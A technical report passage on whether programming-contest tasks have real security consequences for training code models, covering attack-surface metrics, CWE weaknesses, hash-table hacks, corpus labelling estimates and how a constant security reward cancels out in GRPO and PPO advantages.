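One program has a larger attack surface than a similar one if its three sets include everything in the other's and at least one of them includes something more. Manadhata and colleagues prove that the program with the larger surface then allows every potential attack that the other allows, and more. The main step in the proof is that if only one of the programs has the entry point *m*, only that program can have a run in which the attacker sends data through *m*. A "potential attack" here is any run in which data crosses the program's boundary, so the theorem doesn't show that any of these attacks would work.

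Some opportunities are worth more than others, so each item also has a ratio of damage potential to effort. For a method, the damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains them. The effort depends on the access rights that the attacker needs in order to use it. The measured attack surface consists of three totals, one for each set:

(sum of ratios in M, sum of ratios in C, sum of ratios in I)

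Suppose anonymous access counts as 1, an ordinary user account as 3 and full control of the machine as 5. If `read_report` runs on a web server with the privileges of an ordinary account and anyone can call it, its ratio is 3/1 = 3. On someone's own computer, running it requires an ordinary account and gives only that account's privileges, so the ratio is 3/3 = 1.

The calculation assumes that every method has an exploitable flaw, since nobody can reliably predict which ones do. It therefore measures a program's exposure, not the quality of its code. The idea is useful for judging training data because the task largely determines a program's exposure, so a trainer can assess it before the model writes any code.

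Manadhata and colleagues tried the method on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD (28,000 lines of C) and Wu-FTPD (26,000 lines). They found entry and exit points by looking for methods that call library functions such as `read` and `fwrite`, and found channels and untrusted files by watching the servers run. Manadhata and Wing later published a journal article on the metric, *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011).

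### Measuring the Backspace program

The same search works on the Backspace program. Its entry points are the lines that call `input` and the function `can_type`, which receives the words those lines read. Its exit point is the line that calls `print`. Its channels are standard input and standard output. The program has no untrusted data items because it opens no files and keeps nothing between runs.

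The formal attack surface is therefore small but not empty. It is harmless because of the ratio, which is 1 for each method with the numbers above. In training, the grader starts the program, supplies its input and reads its output, so nobody gains any rights by choosing a different input. The metric still counts each method's ratio of 1, but the fourth condition rules the attack out.

Totals can also mislead when the systems being compared are very different. Manadhata and colleagues compare a program that has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, to a program that has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first has the larger total but is intuitively safer. Likewise, the attack surfaces of 24,000 contest programs would add up to a large number, although none of the programs offers an attacker anything.

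Other features of contest tasks also limit what an attacker can do. The program usually receives all its input at once, so an attacker can't choose later input based on what it prints. The problem statement guarantees that the input is well formed, and in newer corpora a validator enforces this. The program has no secrets, only the input and what it computes from it. It serves one user, so it can't leak one user's data to another. Any damage to its memory disappears when the process ends and can't affect the next run. If an input makes the program hang, the grader stops it after a few seconds, whereas a web server that hangs is unavailable to everyone.

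All this depends on the setting. If someone puts the `eval` version of Backspace behind a web page where strangers can enter pairs of words, a stranger can run any Python code on the server, even though the program hasn't changed. A static analyser that reads only the program can't tell the two settings apart.

Cleaning a corpus can remove the few tasks that are closer to ordinary software. When Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+, they dropped eight kinds of problems that they considered faulty or unsuitable for training, leaving 11,690 of 13,610. These included April Fools' jokes and problems that make no sense without an image, but also problems that use files for input or output and interactive problems, in which the program takes turns with the judge (to guess a hidden number, for example).

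Leaving out interactive and file problems probably loses little for security. In an interactive problem, the judge follows published rules. In a file problem, the statement normally fixes the file name, so an attacker can't choose the path. But without these problems, a corpus has no tasks in which a program exchanges messages with another program or opens a file.

### Which weaknesses a contest program could have

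The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) contains 956 weaknesses in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks 25 of them using 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). The table below gives the ranks of some of the Top 25, along with two weaknesses that are not on that list.

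| Weakness | Rank | What the program would need | Do contest tasks call for it? | Do ordinary tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 | Output that a browser displays | No, the grader only compares text | No, and they may reject the safe version |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 2 | Database queries built from input | No | No |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | File names that someone else chooses | No | No |
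| Command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | System commands built from input | No | No |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | A call such as `eval` on the input | No, but `eval` is a convenient way to read numbers | No, valid inputs contain only data |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 15 | Stored objects from an untrusted source | No, the input is plain text | No |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 21 | Actions reserved for certain users | No | No |
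| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | none | Secrets that need protection | No, though a puzzle may involve a cipher | No, they check only the output |
| Out-of-bounds write and read (CWE-787, CWE-125) | 5, 8 | Arrays without automatic bounds checks | Yes, in C and C++ | Sometimes, if the program crashes or prints a wrong answer |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | none | Integers of a fixed size | Yes, in C++ and similar languages | Usually, if a test has large enough numbers |
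| Resource exhaustion (CWE-770) | 25 | Time or memory use that an input can drive up | Yes | Yes, if a test contains such an input |

Integer overflow narrowly misses the ranking and appears in MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2025). In a contest, it is mainly a correctness problem. An ordinary C++ integer holds values up to about 2.1 billion, but the sum of 200,000 numbers can easily exceed that. The program then usually prints a wrong answer and fails the test. Python's integers grow as needed, so Python programs don't have this problem.

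Across the whole ranking, 15 of the 25 weaknesses require a web page, a database, user accounts, private data or something else that a contest program has no reason to touch. Another seven are memory errors. These can occur in C++ solutions, but Python checks array bounds and manages memory itself, and Nous Research, for example, asks its model to write Python.

That leaves code injection, resource exhaustion and improper input validation. Improper input validation means accepting input that the program should have rejected, but a contest program doesn't need to reject any input because the problem statement guarantees that it is valid.

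### Buffer overruns and `eval`

Contest programs still contain serious flaws, some of them near the top of MITRE's ranking. Out-of-bounds writes rank fifth, and MITRE lists 12 vulnerabilities of this type as known to have been used in real attacks.

Suppose a C++ solution to Backspace reserves exactly 100,000 characters for each word:

```cpp
char s[100000], t[100000];
scanf("%s %s", s, t);
```

Text stored this way ends with a zero byte, so a word of 100,000 letters takes 100,001 bytes, and the last one is written outside `s`. If the compiler has placed `t` directly after `s`, the second word overwrites the zero byte, and the first word runs on into the second. In the earlier test with 100,000 `a`s and the word `b`, the program reads the first word as ending in `b`, prints `YES` and fails. If unused memory follows `s`, the program prints `NO` and passes.

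An attacker might use an overrun like this on a server to change data that controls what the program does next, but in a contest the overrun damages only a process that is about to end.

The same goes for `eval`. Only the trainer chooses the input, and the trainer can already run any code in the sandbox.

The strongest argument for applying a security reward to contest programs is that models learn habits. If training rewards `eval(input())` as much as `int(input())`, a model may keep using `eval` in programs that take input from strangers. Llama 3.3 wrote such an `eval` call in its patch for Qiskit, although nobody has shown that it learned this from contest problems. A trainer could use contest problems to discourage the habit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) does this on problems from APPS+, with a penalty based on warnings from the static analyser Bandit.

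This is a reasonable but narrow use of contest problems. The model can learn to avoid calls that an analyser flags, even where they are harmless. It can't learn to work out who might attack a program and what they would gain, because nobody would gain anything by attacking a contest program. Judging the short patch for `read_report` requires that reasoning. The patch contains no notorious call like `eval`, but it joins a folder and a file name, which is safe or unsafe depending on who chose the name. A trainer can measure how much a penalty for flagged calls changes the rewards on contest problems.

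A trainer doesn't need a separate security reward for memory errors. AddressSanitizer adds checks for them to a C or C++ program during compilation. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) explains that AddressSanitizer surrounds each piece of memory with a forbidden zone and detects writes into that zone. It also detects the use of memory that the program has already released.

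In the Backspace example, AddressSanitizer would report the extra byte wherever the compiler had placed `t`, and the grader could count the report as a failed test. The checks make a program 1.5 to 3 times slower, so the time limit would have to be longer. They also miss some errors, such as a write that jumps over the forbidden zone or one that stays inside a single larger object. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a related tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, detects errors such as integer overflow and division by zero.

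### Hacks on hash tables

Contest programs on Codeforces have real attackers. In the hacking phase of a contest, competitors may look for an input that makes a rival's program fail. If they find one, the rival loses credit for that problem. This meets all four conditions: the attacker is untrusted, the input is the channel, the score is worth protecting, and the attacker has no other way to lower it.

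Some hacks exploit a weakness that also matters outside contests. A hash table stores each item in a numbered slot so that a program can find it without searching through all the others. In the widely used gcc compiler, the C++ hash table `unordered_map` divides a whole number by a prime and uses the remainder as the slot. In a table with seven slots, 7, 14, 21 and 28 all have remainder 0, so they share a slot and the program has to search through them one by one.

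The Codeforces user neal looked up the primes in gcc's source code and explained in a blog post how to exploit them. Multiples of 107,897 work well against gcc 7 and later. Inserting 100,000 numbers that all share one slot takes about 5 billion comparisons, while well-spread numbers need only about one each.

To fix this, neal makes the slots unpredictable by adding the same random number to every item and then scrambling the digits of the result. The addition alone isn't enough, because items with the same remainder would still have the same remainder. With this change, inserting 200,000 numbers chosen for the attack took about 0.03 seconds.

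The same weakness would be a security flaw in a web server that puts numbers from its visitors into an unprotected table, because one visitor could send a list that keeps the server busy while everyone else waits. The same repair works for both the contest program and the server.

But a model can learn this repair without a security reward. A hack has to meet the constraints in the problem statement, so it can serve as an ordinary test. A program with an unprotected hash table exceeds the time limit on that test and gets no reward, while a protected one passes. The Codeforces user __dopamIne reports that for problem 2131C, the same program exceeds the time limit with `unordered_map` and passes with `map`, which sorts its items instead of hashing them.

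This works only if the corpus contains such a test. djm03178, another Codeforces user, calls hash tables "super dangerous" on that site, and neal notes that a successful hack becomes an official test. But according to the USACO Guide, a training site for the American computing olympiad, no olympiad problem has historically included such a test.

Open corpora probably contain few attack tests, even for Codeforces problems. An attack needs thousands of numbers, and Codeforces truncates tests that long when it publishes them. Random mutation is unlikely to produce a long list of multiples of 107,897.

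A generous time limit can also hide the weakness. After a reader suggested different settings for the hash table, neal found another prime that slowed it from around 0.02 seconds to 1.15 seconds. A one-second limit would catch this slowdown, but Nous Research's 15-second limit would not. The trainer can fix both problems by adding tests and tightening the limit, which improves the functional reward.

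### A security scan of LeetCode solutions

In *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore* (2023), Liu, Tang and colleagues had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, solve 728 LeetCode problems in five languages. They scanned the C, C++ and Java solutions for security flaws with CodeQL, a static analyser, looking for only five types of weakness, all involving memory or integer overflow. They left Python and JavaScript out of the scan because they found no suitable checks for algorithm problems in those languages.

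They kept the scan narrow because code for such problems often doesn't manage system resources, communicate over a network or do other security-sensitive things. They therefore didn't look for path traversal or injection in the LeetCode solutions.

CodeQL flagged 183 of roughly 2,200 solutions. Of these, 168 allocated memory without checking whether the allocation succeeded. If it fails, the program will probably crash, which is a nuisance on a server but only a failed test in a contest. The other 15 had problems such as a possible buffer overflow.

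The scan found no integer overflows, but the solutions may still have had some. Several of the CodeQL checks look for calculations that use values from an untrusted source. A LeetCode function receives its values from whatever code calls it, so those checks have no untrusted source to start from.

Liu and colleagues also gave the same model 54 coding tasks designed around 18 types of weakness. Of the 2,983 valid programs it wrote, 994 (33 per cent) had the weakness their task was designed around. One task called for a C program that opens a requested file in a particular folder, and all 59 valid answers allowed path traversal. In another, all 59 allowed command injection.

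The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the second set of tasks was chosen to provoke flaws and had different checks. Still, they show that a model can write very unsafe code on other tasks even when its LeetCode solutions show little sign of it. For example, scanning those solutions would tell us almost nothing about how the model handles file names.

The LeetCode judge already catches some memory errors. In one solution, the model allocated too little memory to store the row sizes of its answer, and the judge reported a "heap-buffer-overflow". AddressSanitizer uses the same name for this error, so LeetCode probably compiles solutions with that tool or a similar one.

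### What a contest needs before it can score security

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) notes that ordinary programming contests generally ignore security, and describes a contest that scores it. Teams first build a program, then attack other teams' programs, then repair their own. Each phase lasts about two weeks.

In one of the contests, the task was to keep a log for an art gallery. A program called `logappend` records when people enter and leave rooms, and `logread` answers questions about their movements. Both require a secret token. To make security part of the task, Ruef and colleagues added several things that a contest problem normally lacks:

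- **A security goal.** Someone who has the log file but not the token must not be able to learn or change what the log contains.
- **Stored data that an attacker can reach.** The log persists between runs, so in the formal definition it belongs to the set I, which is empty for Backspace.
- **Attackers with defined powers.** The attacking teams received the source code of the programs and sample logs, but not the tokens.
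- **A way to recognise a successful attack.** To prove that they could read a log, attackers submitted a question and its answer, and the contest system checked the answer with the real token. To prove that they could alter a log, they submitted a changed version. The attack succeeded if `logread` accepted the change and gave a wrong answer.
- **A price for each flaw.** A successful attack on security cost the builders four times as many points as an ordinary bug, and a crash from a memory error cost twice as many.

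These additions matter because an insecure program can score higher on ordinary tests. A team might make `logappend` faster by encrypting each record separately instead of the whole log. An attacker can then copy or reorder records, even without being able to read them. The program still passes every correctness test, so a reward based on correctness and speed would favour the insecure design.

In the other task, teams wrote programs for a cash machine and a bank that communicate over a network, with an attacker in between. One team's programs accepted the same message twice, so an attacker could record a withdrawal and send it again, and the bank would take the money a second time. To detect this, the contest system repeated the customer's commands on a reference program without the attacker and compared the account balances.

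Only programs that passed all the correctness tests went on to the attack phase, so those tests had missed every security flaw the attackers found. Attacks on data integrity were far more common than leaks or crashes. C and C++ programs were more likely to have security flaws than programs in other languages, almost entirely because of memory errors.

Automatic checking made the contest manageable. In the gallery contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests, and the system rejected 15,314 of them without human help. But it couldn't judge everything, and in the cash machine task it ignored programs that hung, because an attacker on the network can always cause a hang by blocking messages.

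*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning. Before training starts, a language model reads sample solutions and writes a fixed set of attacks for each task. The security reward is 0 if any attack produces a visible violation, and 1 otherwise.

A trainer would have to invent a victim to use such a reward for Backspace. For example, the task could say that the program runs behind a public web page, on a server with a private file. An attacker could then enter code that prints the file where the program expects the number of pairs. The `eval` version would reveal the file, and the `int` version would stop with an error.

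## Estimating how many tasks in a corpus have security consequences

Whether an attack is possible depends mostly on the task, so a trainer can label a random sample of tasks before training to estimate how many have security consequences. The share of such tasks determines how often a security reward has anything to act on. Thinking Machines Lab's recipe for the DeepCoder data uses 128 problems per training step. If 1 per cent of the problems had security consequences, a typical step would include one or two.

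### Drawing and labelling a sample

1. Remove duplicates, including reworded versions of the same task.
2. Apply the filters planned for the training run, such as dropping tasks that the model always solves.
3. Draw tasks at random from each source in the corpus.
4. Have two people or two models label every task without seeing each other's answers.
5. Discuss the disagreements and settle on one label.
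6. Calculate the share and its uncertainty for each source, then combine the sources according to their size.

The labellers decide whether a plausible solution could contain a weakness that lets someone harm somebody else. If they decide it could, they should also write down who the attacker is, what the attacker would send and what the attacker would gain. The type of weakness alone doesn't determine the answer, as these invented tasks show.

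| Task | Possible weakness | Security consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the numbers in a nested list | Recursion so deep that the program crashes | No, only the person running it is affected |
| Read nested messages sent to a server | The same | Yes, one sender can stop the service for everyone |
| Shuffle cards for a game of patience | Predictable random numbers | No |
| Create a code for resetting a password | The same | Yes, someone who predicts the code can take over the account |

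When few tasks have security consequences, labellers agree on most tasks even if they disagree about which ones do. Suppose two people label 300 tasks. One marks 8 as having security consequences, the other marks 10, and 5 tasks are on both lists. They agree on 292 tasks, or 97 per cent, but on only 5 of the 13 that either of them marked. If they settle on 7 after discussion, the estimate is 2.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 per cent.

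Two models may miss the same kinds of security consequences, so a person should check some of the tasks that both labeled harmless, as well as those they flagged.

### What a sample can rule out

A random sample may contain no tasks with security consequences even if the corpus has some. If their true share is *p*, the chance that *n* random tasks include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a share of 1 per cent and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding none in a sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a share of about 1 per cent, which would be 240 of the 24,000 DeepCoder problems.

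If a random sample contains no tasks with security consequences, the upper limit on their share of the corpus is, as a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the sample size. A limit of 0.1 per cent therefore requires a sample of about 3,000 tasks.

Sampling each source separately lets a trainer study a small source closely, but the combined estimate must then weight each source by its size. Suppose a corpus has 20,000 contest problems and 2,000 repository tasks. A trainer labels 300 of each and finds security consequences in none of the contest problems and 30 of the repository tasks. Applying the 10 per cent rate to the 2,000 repository tasks gives an estimate of 200 tasks out of 22,000, or 0.9 per cent. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 30 out of 600, or 5 per cent.

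### The count in SecPI

The most useful published count comes from SecPI, in which Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode's roughly 487,000 machine-written problems and had a language model flag those that could involve a security weakness. The model flagged 1,327, or about 2.7 per cent of the sample.

At this sample size, chance alone would change the result by less than 0.2 percentage points. Labeling errors are a bigger concern.

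The model read each task with a solution and listed weaknesses in that solution and in other possible ones. It also indicated whether the danger depended on direct user input. Its prompt included an instruction to be very conservative. Wang and colleagues kept every task with at least one listed weakness, whether or not the danger depended on direct user input. This test is looser than one based on who could be harmed, because a program can have a listed weakness that no one is in a position to exploit.

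The most common weaknesses were uncontrolled recursion (210 tasks), path traversal (201), error messages that reveal information (133), weak random numbers (126) and excessive memory allocation (107). Recursion and memory problems are often plain bugs rather than security flaws. Dropping every task with either label would leave at least 1,010 tasks, or 2.1 per cent. Some of the remaining labels are also doubtful. Weak random numbers, for example, are harmless in a card game. The path traversal labels are more convincing, but they cover only 0.4 per cent of the tenth.

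Even a fairly accurate classifier can overestimate a small share. Suppose 0.8 per cent of tasks have security consequences, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would flag 2.7 per cent of the corpus, and most of those flags would be wrong. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the classifier in their main text and o3-mini in the appendix, and they give the number of different weaknesses as 78 in one place and 100 in the other. The number of tasks is the same in both, but it is unclear which model someone repeating the count should use.

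KodCode also labels 940 of the 1,327 flagged tasks "easy", based on how often GPT-4o's solutions passed the tests. A trainer who drops tasks that their model always solves could therefore remove many of the tasks needed for a security reward, so the sample should come from the corpus after filtering.

### Where the flagged tasks came from

The 1,327 tasks come from only three of KodCode's twelve subsets: 84.1 per cent from "Filter", 10.2 per cent from "Apps" and 5.7 per cent from "Package". The subset names are misleading without the description in *KODCODE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

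| Subsets | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|
| Prefill | A model completed openings such as "Write a Python function that" |
| Leetcode, Codeforces, Apps, Taco, Code Contests | GPT-4o wrote new questions modelled on existing contest and interview problems |
| Algorithm, Data Structure | A model turned code examples into questions |
| Docs | A model turned the documentation of Python libraries into questions |
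| Filter | Seven open models wrote questions, and another model selected from them |
| Package, Evol | Two existing machine-written collections supplied the starting material |

"Apps" refers to the contest corpus APPS, not to applications. The 136 flagged tasks from this subset are new questions in the style of APPS problems. They don't show that the original contest problems have an attack surface, because GPT-4o may have changed the setting, and the flags may include ordinary recursion or memory bugs.

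The large share from Filter is more surprising, because the way Xu and colleagues selected its questions probably lowered the number of security-relevant tasks. A model sorted about 186,000 questions into categories, and they kept only the 89,000 good ones whose main category was implementing an algorithm or writing a function. This removed questions filed mainly under security, database operations or connecting to other services. Security-relevant tasks can still remain, because a request to write a function may involve opening a file or creating a password.

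Nine subsets contributed no flagged tasks. One is Docs, although it draws on the documentation of Flask, a framework for building web applications. Four others contain problems in the style of contests and interviews, as Apps does. GPT-4o wrote the questions in all five in the same way, so it seems odd that Apps has 136 flagged tasks and the other four have none.

A likelier explanation is that the tenth did not include all twelve subsets, perhaps because it was one continuous part of the file. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. Unless they drew it at random from all twelve, the 2.7 per cent doesn't apply to KodCode as a whole, and the absence of the contest subsets isn't evidence about contest problems.

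About 168,000 of the 447,000 KodCode problems that Xu and colleagues count are reworded copies of other problems in the collection, with the question rewritten as a function to complete. A task and its copy in the same sample provide less information than two unrelated tasks.

### Counts on contest and repository corpora

Other researchers have instead counted flaws in the programs that models write. *SecureCodeRL* tested three models on stdin/stdout problems from APPS+, a version of APPS. The static analyser Bandit and a simple text search raised no warnings for 96.3 per cent of DeepSeek-6.7B's programs, 99.5 per cent of CodeLlama-7B's and 99.7 per cent of StarCoder2-7B's.

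StarCoder2-7B looked cleanest but also wrote the most broken code. Only 20.2 per cent of its programs were valid Python, compared with 83.4 per cent of DeepSeek-6.7B's, and Bandit can't analyse a program it can't parse. If the broken programs counted as clean, the share of valid programs with a warning could be as high as 4.4 per cent for DeepSeek-6.7B, 1.0 per cent for CodeLlama-7B and 1.5 per cent for StarCoder2-7B. The number of tasks with real security consequences is probably much smaller, since risky calls such as `eval` rarely matter on contest problems.

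In a later trial with 20 problems, Bandit flagged none of the programs. By the calculation above, this result doesn't rule out a rate of 14 per cent.

For repository tasks, the closest count comes from Sajadi and colleagues, who confirmed 135 new flaws in Llama 3.3's patches for about 21,000 SWE-bench issues, so at most about 0.6 per cent of the issues were affected. Even this limit probably underestimates the share of tasks with security consequences, because a task can have them even if one model writes a safe patch for it.

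The result also depends on the model. Sajadi and colleagues found 3 flaws in GPT-5.4 nano's patches for the test issues, compared with 44 in OpenHands' patches. Of those 44 flaws, 35 were in patches for three issues, so counting flaws instead of tasks would be a misleading way to estimate how much of the corpus has security consequences.

Published labels for repository tasks don't fill the gap:

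- *SWE-Bench++* (2025) sorts nearly 500 tasks by the kind of change. Bug fixes make up 61 per cent and new features 31 per cent, but no category covers security, so a security repair would probably count as a bug fix.
- *SWE-Compass* (2025) includes "Security Engineering" among the labels it applies to 2,480 tasks from five benchmarks. The label describes the area of software, so an ordinary web application that handles uploaded files could easily fall under another heading.
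- The `security_bug` label that Badertdinov and colleagues include in SWE-rebench V2 would miss ordinary tasks that a model could solve insecurely.

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four general collections, SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and both versions of SWE-rebench, with collections made for security. It lists the number of weakness types for each security collection but for none of the general ones. A trainer who wants to know what share of the tasks in a general collection have security consequences will have to label a sample.

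### Training on the flagged tasks

Even a small share of a large corpus can provide enough tasks to train a model by imitation. Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek R1 to solve the 1,327 tasks by identifying possible weaknesses, writing working code and then checking the code for those weaknesses. They trained other models on the reasoning and solutions but left out the security instructions, so that the models would learn to account for security without being prompted. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole process cost less than 100 dollars.

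The table shows the results for QwQ 32B, in per cent. BaxBench is a security benchmark like CWEval, but its tasks require writing complete web servers. The BaxBench figures are for a version of the model that was first trained on this format.

| | CWEval, correct and secure | BaxBench, correct and secure | LiveCodeBench, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 18.4 | 59.4 |
| Before training, with the security prompt | 60.7 | 18.4 | 59.4 |
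| After training, without the prompt | 62.2 | 22.0 | 52.6 |

The prompt alone produced most of the improvement on CWEval, so the model could already avoid many of these weaknesses without training. Only training improved the results on BaxBench.

The share of working CWEval programs that were also secure rose from 57.5 to 87.5 per cent, but together with the figures in the table, this implies that the share of programs that worked at all fell from about 84 to 71 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ 32B and a smaller Qwen model each lost about 7 points, while two other models gained about 2.

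Training on a random third of the data (437 tasks) was enough to raise the share of working programs that were secure by more than 20 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tasks mattered by using the same method on equally large sets of LiveCodeBench contest problems and of KodCode tasks that the classifier had not flagged. The results are for QwQ 32B on CWEval.

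| Training tasks | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 57.5 |
| Contest problems | 45.9 | 65.0 |
| Unflagged KodCode tasks | 55.8 | 83.4 |
| Flagged KodCode tasks | 62.2 | 87.5 |

Training on the contest problems made the model's working programs somewhat more secure, but the model wrote fewer programs that were both correct and secure. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problems had no real security concerns to discuss, so the teacher mostly invented them.

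The unflagged tasks produced more than half as much improvement as the flagged ones. The classifier may have missed some relevant tasks, or the model may have learned from the teacher's habit of checking for weaknesses even where it found none.

Wang and colleagues trained a model by imitation, without a reward, so it could copy the teacher's reasoning even when the finished program had nothing to protect. A reward that measures actual harm gives every program for such a task the same security score, so the model can't learn about security from that reward. The share of tasks with security consequences therefore matters more for reinforcement learning than their results suggest.

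## Whether an added security score changes what the model learns

A security reward usually enters training as one term in a sum. The grader gives each program a test score F and a security score S, and the total reward is

R = *a*F + *b*S

where the weights *a* and *b* determine how much each score counts. On contest problems almost every program gets the same S, and a score that is the same throughout a rollout group has no effect on training.

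### Why a constant score cancels

Papers call the adjustment that Nous Research computes for each program its advantage. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which

advantage = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

and the mean and standard deviation cover the programs in one group. Suppose S has the same value *c* for all of them. Every reward then contains *bc*, and so does the mean, so the subtraction removes it:

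R − mean of R = (*a*F + *bc*) − (*a* × mean of F + *bc*) = *a* × (F − mean of F)

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change their spread, so the standard deviation of R is *a* times that of F. Dividing by it removes *a* as well:

advantage = (F − mean of F) / (standard deviation of F)

This is the advantage that the tests alone would give, whether *c* is high or low. If all eight programs for Backspace read the number of pairs with `eval`, a static analyser flags all eight, and the model learns no more about `eval` than if all eight had used `int`. The same holds if S differs from task to task, as long as it is the same within each group.

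Some versions of GRPO, such as those in Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). The constant still cancels in these versions, but *a* remains. With *a* = 0.6, every advantage is 0.6 times what the tests alone would give, so the security score only makes the model learn more slowly.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, doesn't compare programs within a group. It uses a value model, a second model that learns to predict the reward, and the advantage is roughly the actual reward minus the prediction. Suppose the value model would predict V if the reward were *a*F. When every reward also contains *bc*, it learns to predict V + *bc*, and the constant cancels again:

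(*a*F + *bc*) − (V + *bc*) = *a*F − V

Until the value model has learned this, every program looks better than expected. That favours no program over another on average, but it makes the updates noisier. If S is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the value model must also predict S from the task text, so S cancels less exactly than in GRPO.

### One flagged program in a group of eight

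Suppose three of eight programs pass the tests, and the weights are *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. If S is 1 for all eight, the passing programs earn 1.0 and the failing ones 0.4. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.29, so the advantages are 1.29 and −0.77. With the tests alone, the rewards would be 1 and 0, the mean 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the advantages would be the same.

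Now suppose the analyser flags one program, which lowers its S to 0. The table shows the advantages.

| Program | None flagged | One passing program flagged | One failing program flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, clean | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.21 |
| Passing, flagged | – | 0.10 | – |
| Failing, clean | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| Failing, flagged | – | – | −1.63 |

In the middle column, the security score works as intended, and training now reinforces the two clean working programs much more than the flagged one. The flagged program still scores slightly above the group's average, so training makes it a little more likely. If the weights add up to 1, *b* has to exceed about 0.42 to push the flagged program below the average. At *b* = 0.5, the weight used in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, a flagged program that works earns the same reward as a clean one that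 fails every test.

The weight stops mattering when all eight programs pass. If the analyser flags one of them, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether *b* is 0.4 or 0.01, because the division stretches any difference to the same size. (*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of programs. For a group of eight, this shrinks every advantage by about 6 per cent and changes nothing else.)

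This means that when every program in a group passes, a single false alarm determines everything the model learns from that group. Without the security score, the model would learn nothing from it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that, in general, the division helps when rewards are reliable but magnifies noise when rewards are noisy and close together. Without the division, the flagged program's advantage would shrink to −0.35 at *b* = 0.4 and to about −0.01 at *b* = 0.01.

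Liu and colleagues propose computing a separate advantage for each score and adding the advantages. A constant S still contributes nothing, because every program's S equals the mean, but a rare flag gains influence. Before a final step that rescales the whole batch, the flagged working program in the group with three passes would get −0.28, almost as low as the failing programs at −0.31. This larger penalty is useful if the flag marks a real weakness but harmful if the flag is wrong.

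### The trial on APPS+ problems

*SecureCodeRL*, by Suryansh Singh Sijwali and Suman Saha, describes a training run that used this kind of reward on contest problems. F came from the tests, with a weight of 0.6, and S came from Bandit, with a weight of 0.4. Sijwali and Saha first trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B by imitation on problems from APPS+, then trained three variants with PPO.

The score F gives partial credit in stages. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. It can earn up to 0.4 more, depending on the share of tests it passes. The partial credit is meant to give the model something to learn from when almost no program passes, since about a quarter of the failures in an earlier benchmark were programs that printed nothing.

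The paper then evaluates each model on 20 problems. Bandit flagged none of the programs, so S was 1 for all of them and, as the paper acknowledges, couldn't distinguish between them. Only 29 of the 80 programs were valid Python, so the result also rests on less code than the total suggests.

The reported mean rewards are 0.40 for three models and 0.41 for the fourth. A constant S of 1 contributes 0.40, so F accounts for at most about 0.01. Such a small contribution doesn't fit the partial-credit rule, under which every valid program should add something to the reward. The table compares the reported means with the lowest values that the rule allows.

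| Model | Valid Python | Lowest possible mean reward | Reported mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| PPO-continue | 60% | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The reported means would make sense if F in the evaluation was the share of tests passed. Three of the models passed no tests, and PPO-continue passed at least one test on a single problem, which could account for the extra 0.01. Either way, models with a mean reward of 0.40 here solve almost nothing. Someone who watches only the total reward during training could mistake the constant for progress.

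Sijwali and Saha didn't train a model without the security score for comparison, although they list this as a next step. If S was as constant during training as in the evaluation, the two models would differ only by chance.

### Why broken code looks clean

S sometimes varies on contest problems. In Sijwali and Saha's larger benchmark, the share of programs with a warning ranged from 0.3 to 3.7 per cent across models. But the models with fewer warnings also wrote less valid Python. StarCoder2-7B had the least of both, DeepSeek-6.7B had the most, and CodeLlama-7B was in between, with 48.9 per cent valid Python.

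Bandit's source code shows how this can happen. In an older version, *manager.py* catches the error that a malformed program causes, puts the file on a list of skipped files and adds nothing to the findings. A grader that only counts findings therefore gets zero, as it would for a harmless program.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect when models were given static analysers' warnings while writing or revising code. One method cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs with a warning from 74.0 to 1.4 per cent. However, more than half of the programs without a warning didn't work (52.0 per cent of all programs).

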